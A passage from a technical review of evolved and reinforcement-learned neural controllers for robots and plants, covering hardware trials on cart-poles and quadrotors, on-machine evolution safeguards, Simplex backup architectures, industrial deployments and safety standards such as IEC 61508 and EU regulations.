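Each trial on the real cart-pole lasted 20 seconds, and a powerful fan blew on the apparatus in half of them. The table shows how long each controller took to settle.

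| Starting distance from target | Fan | Linear controller | Evolved without noise | Evolved with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | off | 19.1 s | 15.4 s | 1.2 s |
| 0.20 m | off | 20.0 s | 14.0 s | 1.4 s |
| 0.28 m | off | 19.3 s | 18.8 s | 1.7 s |
| 0.10 m | on | 18.4 s | 18.2 s | 1.4 s |
| 0.20 m | on | 19.4 s | 19.0 s | 1.7 s |
| 0.28 m | on | 2.4 s | 20.0 s | 1.2 s |

The network evolved with noise settled fastest in every condition. However, the paper gives only one settling time for each condition, and single trials seem to vary a great deal, since the linear controller took 2.4 seconds to settle with the fan on and 19.3 seconds with it off. The differences in settling time are also differences in performance rather than safety. All three controllers kept the pole within about 1.4 degrees of upright on average, even with the fan on.

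The quadrotor tests provide better evidence about safety. The aircraft flew between points in an indoor cage measuring 4 by 4 by 2.5 metres. In a detailed simulator from the manufacturer, the linear controller and the two evolved networks had performed about equally well. In the cage, the linear controller was slower, and it failed when the fan was on. Both evolved networks completed the course with and without the fan. This is good evidence that they can tolerate one strong disturbance, but there were too few flights to establish a failure rate.

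Curcio, Cao and Caccamo also argue that the size of the certified region predicts how well a controller will transfer. On the real cart-pole, a network evolved without noise and certified only on the original region failed to balance the pole, while its successor from the last stage succeeded. The argument is plausible because a network that can recover from more states has more room for error. However, the later network had also trained for longer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the larger region from that of the extra training. It does show that a network with a valid certificate can fail on the real machine.

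### Very small networks

In October 2026, much the same team published *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, a study of how small a certified network can be. The networks had two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 units each. The smallest cart-pole network had 19 weights and biases. The researchers trained all five sizes at 50 and 100 commands a second, using either evolution or soft actor-critic. The network either controlled the plant alone or added a correction to a fixed linear controller. The table shows how many of the five sizes passed the statistical check.

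| Training method | Cart-pole, 50 Hz | Cart-pole, 100 Hz | Quadrotor, 50 Hz | Quadrotor, 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution, network alone | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Evolution, with linear controller | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning, network alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, with linear controller | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In total, 37 of 40 evolved controllers passed, compared with 6 of 40 from reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning controllers had an easier check, which covered only the original region and set no minimum reward. But they were trained with a smaller computing budget, and reinforcement learning usually uses much larger networks than these.

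The evolved networks needed between 0.5 and 7.5 kilobytes of memory. On a low-power microcontroller they took 10 to 259 microseconds to produce a command, less than 2.6% of the time available, and the delay barely varied. This removes one source of the reality gap, because even a correct command can destabilise a machine if it arrives late.

The researchers tested the certified controller from each group that had performed best in simulation on a real cart-pole. The evolved network alone balanced the pole reliably at both 50 Hz and 100 Hz. The evolved network with the linear controller oscillated slightly at 50 Hz and continuously at 100 Hz. The reinforcement learning network alone was severely unstable at 100 Hz, the only frequency at which one had been certified. The reinforcement learning network with the linear controller oscillated at both frequencies.

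For the quadrotor, all ten evolved networks with a linear controller had passed the check, and in the manufacturer's simulator the chosen ones flew better than the evolved networks that worked alone. In real flight, the chosen networks with a linear controller crashed at both frequencies, while the networks working alone completed the course.

The researchers blame the linear controller. The command in this design is

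u = π_θ(x) + Kx

where K is a fixed matrix calculated from an approximate model of the quadrotor. Evolution can change θ but not K. If the model is wrong, the linear part gives wrong commands, and the network has learned to correct it only for the errors that occur in the simulator.

This explanation is probably right but incomplete. In the Curr-ES trials, a similar linear controller flew the real quadrotor without crashing when the fan was off, so the linear part alone may not have caused the crashes. The one-variable plant shows how adding a correction can make things worse. Suppose the linear part is −x. In the simulator, the plant then keeps 20% of its error at each step, and evolution can remove the rest by adding a correction of −0.2x. If the real motor is twice as strong as the simulated one, the linear part alone gives x′ = −0.8x, which oscillates but settles, while the corrected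 controller gives x′ = −1.2x, which diverges. To find out which part caused the quadrotor's crashes, the researchers could fly the linear controller by itself, then repeat the evolution with K calculated from measurements of the real aircraft.

### Reinforcement learning on hardware

Reinforcement learning has a much longer and more varied record on real machines. Aljalbout and colleagues describe drone-racing controllers, trained in simulation, that have beaten human champions, as well as four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and robot arms that assemble parts. According to the survey *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), most current work on two-legged walking robots trains the controller in simulation and then moves it to the hardware, although the transfer takes considerable effort.

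Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GPO*, trained controllers for four-legged and six-legged robots and ran them on the hardware without further training. In *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits* (2025), a controller trained on 2.46 billion simulated samples switched a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, between gaits. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025) describes a controller that learned to move a robot arm entirely inside a neural network trained to imitate a simulator. The controller then moved a real arm to target positions.

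The reinforcement learning controllers used for comparison in the Curr-ES and small-network studies trained for one million steps, about 1/2,500 of the number used for the Go2. They used soft actor-critic, which learns more from each step than the PPO used for the Go2, so the ratio exaggerates the difference. Even so, they are a poor guide to what reinforcement learning can do on hardware after much longer training.

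Hardware trials show what a trained controller can do but seldom how often it fails, which limits their value as evidence of safety. A robot dog that stumbles once in a hundred runs can still appear in an impressive demonstration. Evolved controllers have fewer successes on hardware than reinforcement learning controllers. The Curr-ES networks came with a certificate that most reinforcement learning controllers lack, but it covers only the simulator. No trial described here ran well-resourced controllers of both kinds on the same machine and counted their failures.

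### Remedies compared

Adding noise in simulation is the remedy that takes the least effort. Scheper and colleagues explain that enough noise stops evolution from relying on a simulator's quirks, but the algorithm then needs more trials to tell real improvements from luck. Noise clearly helped on the real cart-pole but was not enough for the robot swarms. One likely reason is that a wrong motor strength, like a constant sensor error, does not average out. In the one-variable plant with g = 1, when the sensor reading is off by 5%, the fragile controller u = −1.2x leaves about 6% of the plant's deviation after each step, while the sturdier u = −0.8x leaves about 40%. Selection with this noise would therefore still favor the fragile controller.

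Domain randomisation, or varying the simulator itself, deals with this problem directly. If g changes from trial to trial between 0.5 and 2, the fragile controller diverges whenever g is above 1.83 and loses to the sturdier one. But the range must not be too wide, because a controller u = −kx is stable only if kg lies between 0.2 and 2.2. No single k can work if the strongest motor is more than 11 times as strong as the weakest. The designer also has to know what to vary. Hagenaars and colleagues varied the motors' response time and still got a network whose commands the real motors could not follow.

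Measuring the real machine may be better than guessing a range. If an engineer finds that g is 2 and corrects the simulator, evolution will find u = −0.6x, which is ideal for the real plant. *KlaskTron* (2026) trained robots to play a table game by reinforcement learning. Its controllers failed immediately on the real table until the researchers added a model of the actuators learned from data. With that model, the controllers transferred even without domain randomisation. Measurement and randomisation also work together. *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines motor measurements, random variation and a wide range of starting positions. A measured model still goes out of date as batteries age and gears wear.

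Another approach selects for transferability. Hasselmann and colleagues describe a method by Koos and colleagues in which the algorithm occasionally runs a controller on the real robot and compares its score with the simulated one. From these comparisons it learns to predict which controllers will score similarly in both settings, and it favours them. This penalises controllers that exploit the simulator in ways nobody has thought of, but it requires running unproven controllers on the machine during the search.

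Restricting what evolution can produce also seems to help. Hasselmann and colleagues credit Chocolate's success to its small set of modules, and Kuckling agrees that modular controllers tend to transfer better, though someone has to write the modules and they limit what the robots can do. Using a small network is not enough, since EvoStick's networks, which had no hidden units and only 50 weights, lost as much performance in the transfer as the larger networks did.

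The last remedy is to let the controller adapt after transfer. Qiu, Garratt and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Crossing the Reality Gap with Evolved Plastic Neurocontrollers*, evolved a spiking network to control the height of a six-rotor aircraft, using a simple linear model. They then evolved rules for strengthening or weakening each connection during flight. When they moved the network to a more detailed simulator, it performed better than the same kind of network with fixed weights. They did not test it on a real aircraft, so the result is evidence only about transfer between two simulators.

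A controller that adapts its weights in flight can correct unforeseen errors, including those caused by wear, but a safety certificate for fixed weights no longer applies once they change. Engineers can still test the controller statistically if every trial includes the adaptation and lasts as long as a real flight. Proving it safe is harder because each changing weight adds a state variable, as a recurrent unit does.

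## Evolving and running unproven controllers on the machine itself

Another way to deal with the reality gap is to evolve the controller on the real machine, so that every score reflects its friction, delays and worn parts. In *On Self-Adaptive Mutation Restarts for Evolutionary Robotics with Real Rotorcraft*, Howard (2017) evolved flight controllers on a real hexacopter, a drone with six rotors, because he considers it unrealistic to expect an accurate model of every payload and state of wear.

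Evolving controllers on hardware is dangerous because every bad candidate controls the physical machine. When evolution happens in simulation, as in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, only a few finished networks reach the machine. Evolution on hardware starts with random candidates, most of which can't do the task, and mutation keeps producing faulty ones throughout the search. Even as the best candidate improves from generation to generation, the next one to take control may still fail badly.

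It is hard to know how often such experiments break things. Lehman thinks researchers rarely publish reports of damage to their robots because it seems of little scientific interest, so the literature probably makes the practice look safer than it is.

### Evolution on flying machines

The early experiments kept the risk low by using an easy machine or an easy task. *A Staged Approach to Evolving Real-world UAV Controllers* (Howard and Elfes, 2019) describes two of them. In 2003, Floreano and colleagues evolved a controller for a blimp in a large open space. A blimp moves so slowly that it is easy to rescue from a dangerous state. In 2009, Gongora and colleagues evolved control of only a miniature helicopter's height and heading, so that a poor controller would not damage it.

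Howard's hexacopter could move in all directions, within limits. It used PID controllers rather than neural networks. A PID controller, the standard type in industry, calculates each command from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Each candidate was a list of 18 numbers that set the strength of these responses. The same safeguards could protect a machine while evolving a neural network, although a network usually has more numbers to tune and so needs more trials.

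Two nylon wires tied the aircraft to a padded floor and kept it from flipping over. A monitoring program ended the flight if the aircraft tilted by more than 15 degrees, moved sideways faster than 50 centimetres per second, rose above 18 centimetres or drew too much current. Without the height limit, a controller could have balanced the aircraft by pulling against the wires. A random candidate entered the first population only if it kept the aircraft in the air for 0.2 seconds.

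Howard ran evolution ten times for each of four ways of setting the mutation rate. A run ended when all 20 members of the population could complete a 40-second flight in the wind from a fan. This took an average of 70.5 generations with fixed mutation settings and 24.4 with the fastest alternative. With 20 new candidates per generation, the 40 runs must have tried roughly 30,000 controllers on the real aircraft. Howard calls the platform non-destructive but gives no count of crashes or repairs. Still, the aircraft must be fairly well protected to get through so many trials. Howard and Elfes report that a later version of the test bed could run unattended for more than a week.

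The wires had a drawback, which Howard and Elfes discovered when they let some of the evolved controllers fly without them. Several flew worse. Candidates on a short tether had experienced only a small range of positions and speeds, and they had always flown close to the floor, where the air pushed down by the rotors adds thrust:

T/T∞ = 1 / (1 − (R/4z)²)

Here T is the thrust at height z, T∞ is the thrust at the same power far from the ground, and R is the rotor radius. The extra thrust is about 7% at a height of one rotor radius and less than 2% at two. The safety equipment had therefore added a small reality gap.

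To reduce it, Howard and Elfes evolved controllers in two stages. The first used a 22-centimetre tether and ended as soon as one candidate had completed the course three times. They then filled the population with altered copies of that candidate and continued on a 62-centimetre tether. This took an average of 32.5 generations over ten runs, compared with 45.6 over ten runs on the short tether alone. The best controller from each run then flew an unfamiliar course 20 times on the long tether. All ten controllers from the two-stage method coped, but five of the ten from the short tether struggled, many of them oscillating until the monitor ended the flight.

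Evolving a controller on hardware removes the simulator's errors, but the flights provide evidence only for the conditions in which they took place. Howard and Elfes make a stronger claim, that evolving in reality is the only way to guarantee performance in reality. Their results suggest the narrower claim, since the five controllers that struggled had also evolved in reality.

### Pairing a safe controller with a learning one

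Wires and foam can protect a small drone, but not a chemical reactor. Sazonov, Del Gobbo and colleagues, in *Failure-Free Genetic Algorithm Optimization of a System Controller*, a paper from 2002, use a second controller instead. Engineers have already tested this safe controller, which works reliably but not especially well. The learning controller is a neural network whose 33 weights come from a genetic algorithm. For an inverted pendulum on a cart, the procedure has four steps:

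1. The safe controller takes up to five seconds to bring the cart to the middle of its rail and balance the rod.
2. The computer loads the next candidate's weights into the network and gives it control for a fixed period.
3. A switching program checks the state at short intervals. If the cart is more than 10 centimetres from the middle, the rod leans by more than 5.7 degrees, or either moves too fast, the safe controller takes over.
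4. The candidate receives its score, and the next one gets its turn.

The score adds up the squared errors in the cart's position p and the rod's angle a, so lower is better:

F = ∫ [ (p/p_w)² + (a/a_w)² ] dt

where p_w and a_w set the importance of each error. If the safe controller has to step in, the candidate also pays a penalty for the rest of its period, based on the largest possible displacement and angle. A candidate therefore can't improve its score by failing early, and it gets no credit for the safe controller's work.

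The main difficulty is choosing the switching limits. If they are too wide, the safe controller takes over when recovery is no longer possible, but if they are too narrow, the network runs too briefly to be evaluated well, and evolution slows down. The limits also have to allow for the distance the pendulum can travel between two checks. Sazonov and colleagues placed their limits inside the region from which the safe controller could recover, but they left how to guarantee recovery to further research.

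In 50 test runs, the simulated pendulum never dropped its rod or reached the end of the rail. On average, the evolved networks reduced the error in cart position by 49% and the error in rod angle by 21%, compared with the safe controller. The simulation included motor limits, sensor offsets and measurement noise, but it was still not a test on hardware, where the method is meant to be used. A full search tested 100 candidates in each of 520 generations, so on a real pendulum the five-second resets alone would take three days. Evolution also always produced networks that switched the motor between its extremes, which could wear out a real motor.

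### Limiting how far a mutation changes behaviour

A safe controller limits the harm that a bad candidate can do. It may also be possible to produce fewer bad candidates. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, measure how much a mutation δ changes a network's outputs:

D(δ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ+δ(xᵢ) − π_θ(xᵢ)‖²

The inputs x₁ to x_N are sensor readings recorded while the parent network was in control, so the calculation needs no further trials. In the simpler version, the algorithm picks a random direction for the mutation and scales the mutation until D reaches a chosen value. The other version makes smaller changes to sensitive weights, as the Delft method for training business-jet controllers does.

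In a memory task, mutations scaled by sensitivity preserved significantly more of a network's performance than ordinary ones. They also made it possible to evolve networks of up to 101 layers that steered a simulated robot through a maze. But Lehman and colleagues call a mutation "safe" if it does not wreck what the network can already do. They did not test the method on a physical machine or measure damage.

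The method can also underestimate a mutation's effect when the recorded inputs cover only safe situations. Suppose each mutation should change the push on a cart by about 0.1 newtons. If the parent balances the pole well, the lean in its records may average only 0.01 radians, so the algorithm may change the weight on lean by 10. After a knock that tilts the pole by 0.2 radians, the same change alters the push by 2 newtons, at a moment when the correct push matters most. The Delft team avoided this by using records of near-dangerous situations, but on a real machine someone first has to collect such records without an accident.

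### Avoiding candidates that are probably unsafe

A third approach is to predict which candidates are dangerous and not run them. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022) call this safe optimisation in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*. Ordinary constrained optimisation allows any number of constraint violations during the search, but in safe optimisation a violation causes an irreversible loss, so a safety budget limits the number of unsafe trials. This budget is usually zero for medical experiments. Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2024) point out in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* that for robots it can be the number of spare robots.

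The oldest evolutionary method, from 2009, rejects a new candidate if the most similar candidate already tested was unsafe. This is easy to do, but it can only identify unsafe kinds of candidates by running examples of them, and the most similar tested candidate may still be quite different from the new one.

Uchida and colleagues developed a version of CMA-ES that uses distances more carefully. The search begins with a few candidates that engineers already know to be safe. Each tested candidate has a safety value s, such as its greatest tilt, which must not exceed a threshold h. The algorithm fits a statistical model to recent results and uses it to estimate L, the fastest rate at which s changes as the parameters change. Any candidate within a distance

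r = (h − s)/L

of a safe one should then be safe as well. When CMA-ES generates a candidate outside all of these safe zones, the algorithm moves it to the edge of one before testing it. The algorithm also raises its estimate of L when it has little data or has just made an unsafe trial.

For example, if a controller tilts a drone by at most 20 degrees, the limit is 30 degrees, and L is estimated at 5 degrees per unit of distance, the search may move up to two units away from that controller. If that estimate is too low and the true rate is 10 degrees per unit, a controller two units away could tilt the drone by 40 degrees, which exceeds the limit.

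On mathematical test problems with five parameters, the method made no unsafe trials in more than three quarters of runs. With 20 parameters, it made some on two problems early in the search, when it had too little data for a reliable estimate. In a second set of tests, the median number of unsafe trials was zero on every problem, although one search took almost twice as many trials as the comparison methods. The older evolutionary method hardly reduced the number of unsafe trials.

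These tests are much easier than evolving a network on a machine. The safety values contained no noise, whereas a gust can make two flights with the same controller differ. The method also assumes that safety changes gradually with the parameters, but a small change in one weight can determine whether a pole recovers or falls. Networks also have many parameters, and even a small one for cart-pole has 49.

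Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial using a statistical model of the results so far, has a better record on hardware. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) used a safe version of it to tune a real precision positioning machine to an accuracy of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Such methods usually tune only a handful of settings, and they can still violate safety limits. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that violations happen mainly when the algorithm tests the edge of the region it has estimated to be safe, and recommends adding physical interlocks, emergency shutdown conditions or a safety filter.

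### Safe exploration in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has the same problem, but it explores by varying individual actions, so a supervisor can replace one dangerous action and let the trial continue. Lehman mentions a method by Saunders and colleagues in which people block a learner's unsafe actions until a model trained on their decisions can take over. In another method, by Lipton and colleagues, the learner stores its catastrophes and rehearses them so that it learns to avoid them. An evolutionary algorithm that receives only a total score learns much less from a near miss. A supervisor can also correct an evolved network's commands, but then the score partly reflects the supervisor's skill.

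*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) restricts the learner to switching among controllers that already meet a safety condition. None of 40 test runs with a quadrotor ended in an unsafe state, even when the program chose among the controllers at random. Random choice reduced performance and led to an average of 987 switches per run. Forty runs without a failure are too few to show that failures are rare, since at 99% confidence they only rule out failure rates above about 11%. An evolutionary algorithm could search the same set with the same protection, because the protection comes from the set of controllers.

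Lehman argues that learning what is unsafe requires an accurate model, labelled examples of danger, or an overseer who prevents unsafe actions. The methods for evolution and reinforcement learning support this, since none of them can start from scratch on a machine that must not fail. Uchida and colleagues start from candidates known to be safe, and Sazonov and colleagues need a working controller before the search begins.

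### The Simplex architecture

Sazonov and colleagues recommend keeping the safe controller in place after the search ends if the machine may reach states outside the limits within which the network learned. Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, and they first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts: a main controller that performs well but is not fully trusted, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

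Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tried the Simplex architecture with an evolved network on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole upright at its end. The network had 128 hidden units and 769 parameters. CMA-ES trained it in simulation over 250 generations of 50 candidates each. Each trial included random pushes and lasted up to four seconds, ending early if the pole leaned by 20 degrees or the arm turned by 45 degrees. The reward was highest when the motor command was small.

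The backup is a linear controller, and the monitor has to know from which states it can recover. The state x contains the two angles and the two angular velocities. The monitor combines them into one number, V = xᵀPx, which is zero when the pole stands upright and still. The matrix P has to be chosen so that V acts as a Lyapunov function for the plant under the backup controller:

2xᵀP f(x) < 0 for every x other than zero with xᵀPx ≤ c

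where f(x) is the rate at which the state changes when the backup is in control. The backup can then recover from anywhere in this region. Nesti and colleagues used an optimisation program to find the matrix that gives the largest such ellipsoid. Dividing P by c puts the edge of the region at V = 1.

The network stays in control until V reaches 1. The monitor then switches to the backup and returns control to the network only when V has fallen below 0.1. Since V grows with the square of the distance from the upright state, 0.1 corresponds to about 32% of the way to the edge. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching.

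The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. The network runs under Linux, whose timing varies, while the monitor and the backup run under a small real-time operating system on the same chip. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and the control program every 4. In 10,000 measurements, the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds to receive the state and return a command, so the slowest command met the 4-millisecond deadline by only 0.02 milliseconds.

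When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control. Nesti and colleagues plot one such recovery, which shows that the arrangement can work on a real machine with an evolved network. They do not say how many pushes they tried or whether any ended in a fall, so the result does not give a failure rate.

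They also tested a wheeled rover with a network trained by reinforcement learning. Its monitor used laser distance measurements to lower the speed limit near obstacles and to stop the rover if it got too close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within a tenth of a second.

### Does a backup make the main controller's origin irrelevant?

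The monitor's calculation for the pendulum uses only the plant and the backup controller, so an engineer could replace the evolved network with one trained by reinforcement learning, or even with random commands, without changing the region V < 1. This is a strong argument that nobody needs to prove anything about the evolved network, but it depends on several conditions.

The backup has to take over while it can still recover. Suppose the one-variable plant from the section on proofs, x′ = 1.2x + u, has a motor limited to 0.1 in either direction. The backup can hold this plant only between −0.5 and 0.5. At x = 0.45 the state is still within that range, so a monitor that checks only the current state leaves the main controller in charge. If the main controller then commands +0.1, the next state is 0.64, and even when the backup applies −0.1, the state grows to 0.67. To prevent this, the monitor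 has to predict the next state and switch to the backup whenever x is above 0.33. Nesti and colleagues explain that a guarantee for their pendulum would also need such a prediction. They left it out because computing time was limited and their estimated region was conservative, and they report that the problem never occurred in their experiments.

The region also has to be calculated correctly. Nesti and colleagues sampled states on its edge and varied the model's parameters by 5%, and the backup recovered from every sampled state. As they acknowledge, sampling can't rule out states from which it would fail. A larger error in the model, or a motor that weakens with age, could make the true region smaller than the calculated one.

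Even with a correct region, sensor errors can keep the monitor from switching to the backup in time. If a sensor reads 10% too low, the one-variable plant can be at 0.55, where recovery is impossible, while the monitor receives a reading of 0.495 and leaves the main controller running. On the pendulum, the monitor, the backup and the network all rely on the same two angle sensors, so a single sensor fault can affect all three.

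Switching can destabilise a plant even when both controllers are stable. Suppose a plant's state consists of two numbers, p and q. Under controller A, the next p is 2q and the next q is 0. Under controller B, the next q is 2p and the next p is 0. Either controller alone brings any state to zero within two steps. But if they alternate, starting with A at p = 0 and q = 1, the state goes to p = 2 and q = 0, then to p = 0 and q = 4, and it keeps quadrupling every two steps. The two thresholds on the Furuta pendulum guard against this, because the backup has to reduce V by 90% before the network can take over again. Control could still switch back and forth indefinitely, which would continually wear the motor.

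That wear is one reason the main controller still matters. An evolved network could damage the motor by switching it between its extremes, even if the machine never leaves the safe region, and the backup needs the same motor.

How often the main controller needs rescuing also matters, because no real backup is perfect. If the backup fails in one of every 1,000 handovers, a machine whose main controller needs rescuing ten times an hour will fail about once every 100 hours, while one whose controller needs rescuing once every 1,000 hours will fail about once every million hours. Engineers therefore still need evidence of how often the main controller needs rescuing, whether it was evolved or trained by reinforcement learning.

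## Use in service and the safety rules that apply

Engineers often judge an ordinary controller by its record in use, such as years of operation in thousands of identical machines. Evolved neural controllers have almost no such record. There appears to be no well-documented public case of one in long-term service in a process plant, building, engine, vehicle or spacecraft, although companies may run some without publishing details.

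### A coal-fired power station in Hamburg

The nearest case comes from a 200-megawatt power station. *Machine Learning Techniques for Selforganizing Combustion Control* (Schaffernicht, Stephan and colleagues, 2009) describes a controller that uses 12 actuators to set the furnace's total air supply and divide it among six burners. Its task is to reduce nitrogen oxides and to burn the coal with as little excess air as possible, which raises efficiency.

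The team evolved recurrent networks with a method called CoSyNE and scored them on several models of the process, which made it harder for a network to score well because of errors in any one model.

Between 9 and 20 April 2009, the evolved controller alternated with two other learned controllers during normal operation. All three did better than the plant's basic control alone, and the evolved one did so most clearly on excess air. But each controller had only about four days, and differences in load or coal between those days may explain part of the result.

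Schaffernicht and colleagues write that an implementation of their methods was operating the plant. They do not say which controller stayed in use, for how long, or what failures occurred. The only safeguard they describe is indirect. The system sent its settings through the plant's existing control system.

The system also retrained its controller every 12 hours on the last three weeks of data. That makes about 730 networks a year, each of which would need its own safety test.

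Other industrial work seems to have stopped at demonstrations. *Process control using genetically trained neural networks* (1993) presented small evolved networks for plants whose dynamics are poorly known. *Nonlinear, Adaptive Process Control*, a 2001–2002 project of the Neural Networks Research Group at the University of Texas, evolved controllers for a bioreactor with strict operating limits. *Design and experimental evaluation of an evolutionary neural-net based PID controller* (Suzuki, Katayama and Yamamoto, 2002) tested its controller on a pilot-scale heating system. *Engineering industry controllers using neuroevolution* (Hewahi, 2005) compared an evolved controller for temperature and humidity with conventionally trained networks.

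### A chemical plant in Japan

Reinforcement learning has a better-documented case. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, which makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering waste heat.

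ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa trained a controller in a simulator built from plant data. For six months it only made recommendations, which operators reviewed and entered by hand. It then ran the valves for 35 days in January and February 2022 without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Over the following year, it used about 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS then officially adopted it, as PROCESS Worldwide reported in *Yokogawa's Autonomous Control AI to Be Officially Used for Chemical Plant*.

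Fixed rules limit the controller's commands, the plant's alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch the controller off. An ENEOS manager said in 2026, in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, that the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems. That period goes back to the first test, so it must include the trial year. ENEOS operates the plant, and nobody has published a log of alarms, interventions or shutdowns that would let an outsider check the claim.

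### Failure rates in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. Under it, engineers identify each safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high, and assign it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each level sets a limit on dangerous failures, measured per hour for functions that work continuously and per demand for those that act only occasionally.

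These limits are far stricter than the statistical certificates that SMC-ES and similar methods provide. Suppose each test scenario lasts one minute, and every minute of use carries the same independent risk. A certificate that at most 1% of scenarios fail then allows an average of 0.6 failures an hour, and the chance of at least one failure in an hour could be as high as

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

A limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour is 600,000 times lower. Converted to one-minute scenarios, it becomes

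ε = 10⁻⁶ / 60 ≈ 1.67 × 10⁻⁸

and the sampling bound gives the number of trials without a failure for 99% confidence:

N ≥ ln 0.01 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 276 million

The 1% certificate needed 459. The table gives the figures for all four levels.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, less than | Clean one-minute trials | Total operating time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 27.6 million | 53 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 276 million | 526 years |
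| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 billion | 5,300 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 27.6 billion | 53,000 years |

Testing for 276 million minutes is hopeless on a real machine but may be feasible in simulation. At 50 control steps a second, the test would take about 830 billion steps, which a parallel simulator computing a million steps a second would finish in about ten days. The difficulty is then accuracy, because the results support the claim only if the simulator reproduces every kind of failure that occurs once in 60 million minutes. No hardware trial of an evolved controller comes close to checking that.

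The comparison makes the certificates look somewhat worse than they should, because they count every broken constraint, including many that would hurt nobody. A backup controller also lowers the requirement on the main one. If the backup fails in one of every 1,000 handovers, the main controller only has to stay below 10⁻³ failures per hour. Showing that takes about 276,000 trials without a failure, which is easily feasible.

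IEC 61508 encourages engineers to keep safety functions separate from the controller. A controller that performs no safety function does not need a safety integrity level (SIL), but engineers may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for it, however good its record. Any further risk reduction has to come from separate safety functions.

A network that does perform a safety function needs more than a low failure rate, because the standard treats software faults as design mistakes and controls them mainly by prescribing how people specify, write and check the software. Its 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (Harper, about 2000) explains why the usual methods fit learned systems badly. Formal methods can show that a program matches its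 specification, but not that the specified behaviour is right for the real world. An evolved controller usually has no specification of its behaviour, only a fitness function. Proofs about the network and plant together now fill part of this gap, but only for small plants.

Harper relayed blunt advice from safety engineers to design the AI out, to isolate it behind conventional interlocks if that is not possible, and to withdraw from the project if neither is possible. ENEOS in effect chose to isolate the AI.

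The international standards bodies have since begun to address AI directly. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and Class III has no known adequate methods. A small evolved network with a proof or a very large set of tests would probably belong in Class II. The report offers only guidance, and a planned follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add binding requirements.

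### Aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, based on the EU AI Act's requirements. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It applies to supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA plans to cover reinforcement learning later.

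An evolved flight controller fits neither category, because it improves through scored trials. It most resembles reinforcement learning, so its developers will probably have to wait for that extension. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as moving toward such requirements.

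### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, most new machines sold in the EU will have to comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation. It does not cover aircraft, most road vehicles or machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, so most of the hardware on which researchers have tried evolved controllers would be exempt.

The regulation requires that faults and errors in a control system do not lead to hazardous situations, but it sets no hourly failure rate. It also forbids changes to settings or rules during a learning phase if those changes could lead to such situations. Evolving a controller on a factory machine would therefore be lawful only if no candidate controller could create a hazard.

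Stricter requirements apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour". They must stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. If machine learning with such behaviour performs a safety function, an independent body has to assess it before sale.

The term "self-evolving" does not refer to evolutionary algorithms. It clearly covers a controller that retrains itself every 12 hours, like the one in Hamburg. It is less clear whether it covers a network that evolved in simulation and then had its weights fixed. The certification company Intertek (2025) suggests that the term may depend on what a system is capable of as well as when it learns, which could bring fixed networks under the rule. The European Commission's guide should settle this, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported on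 11 November 2026 that the Commission guide's editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and tests of accuracy and robustness. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an independent assessment. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition and the dates.

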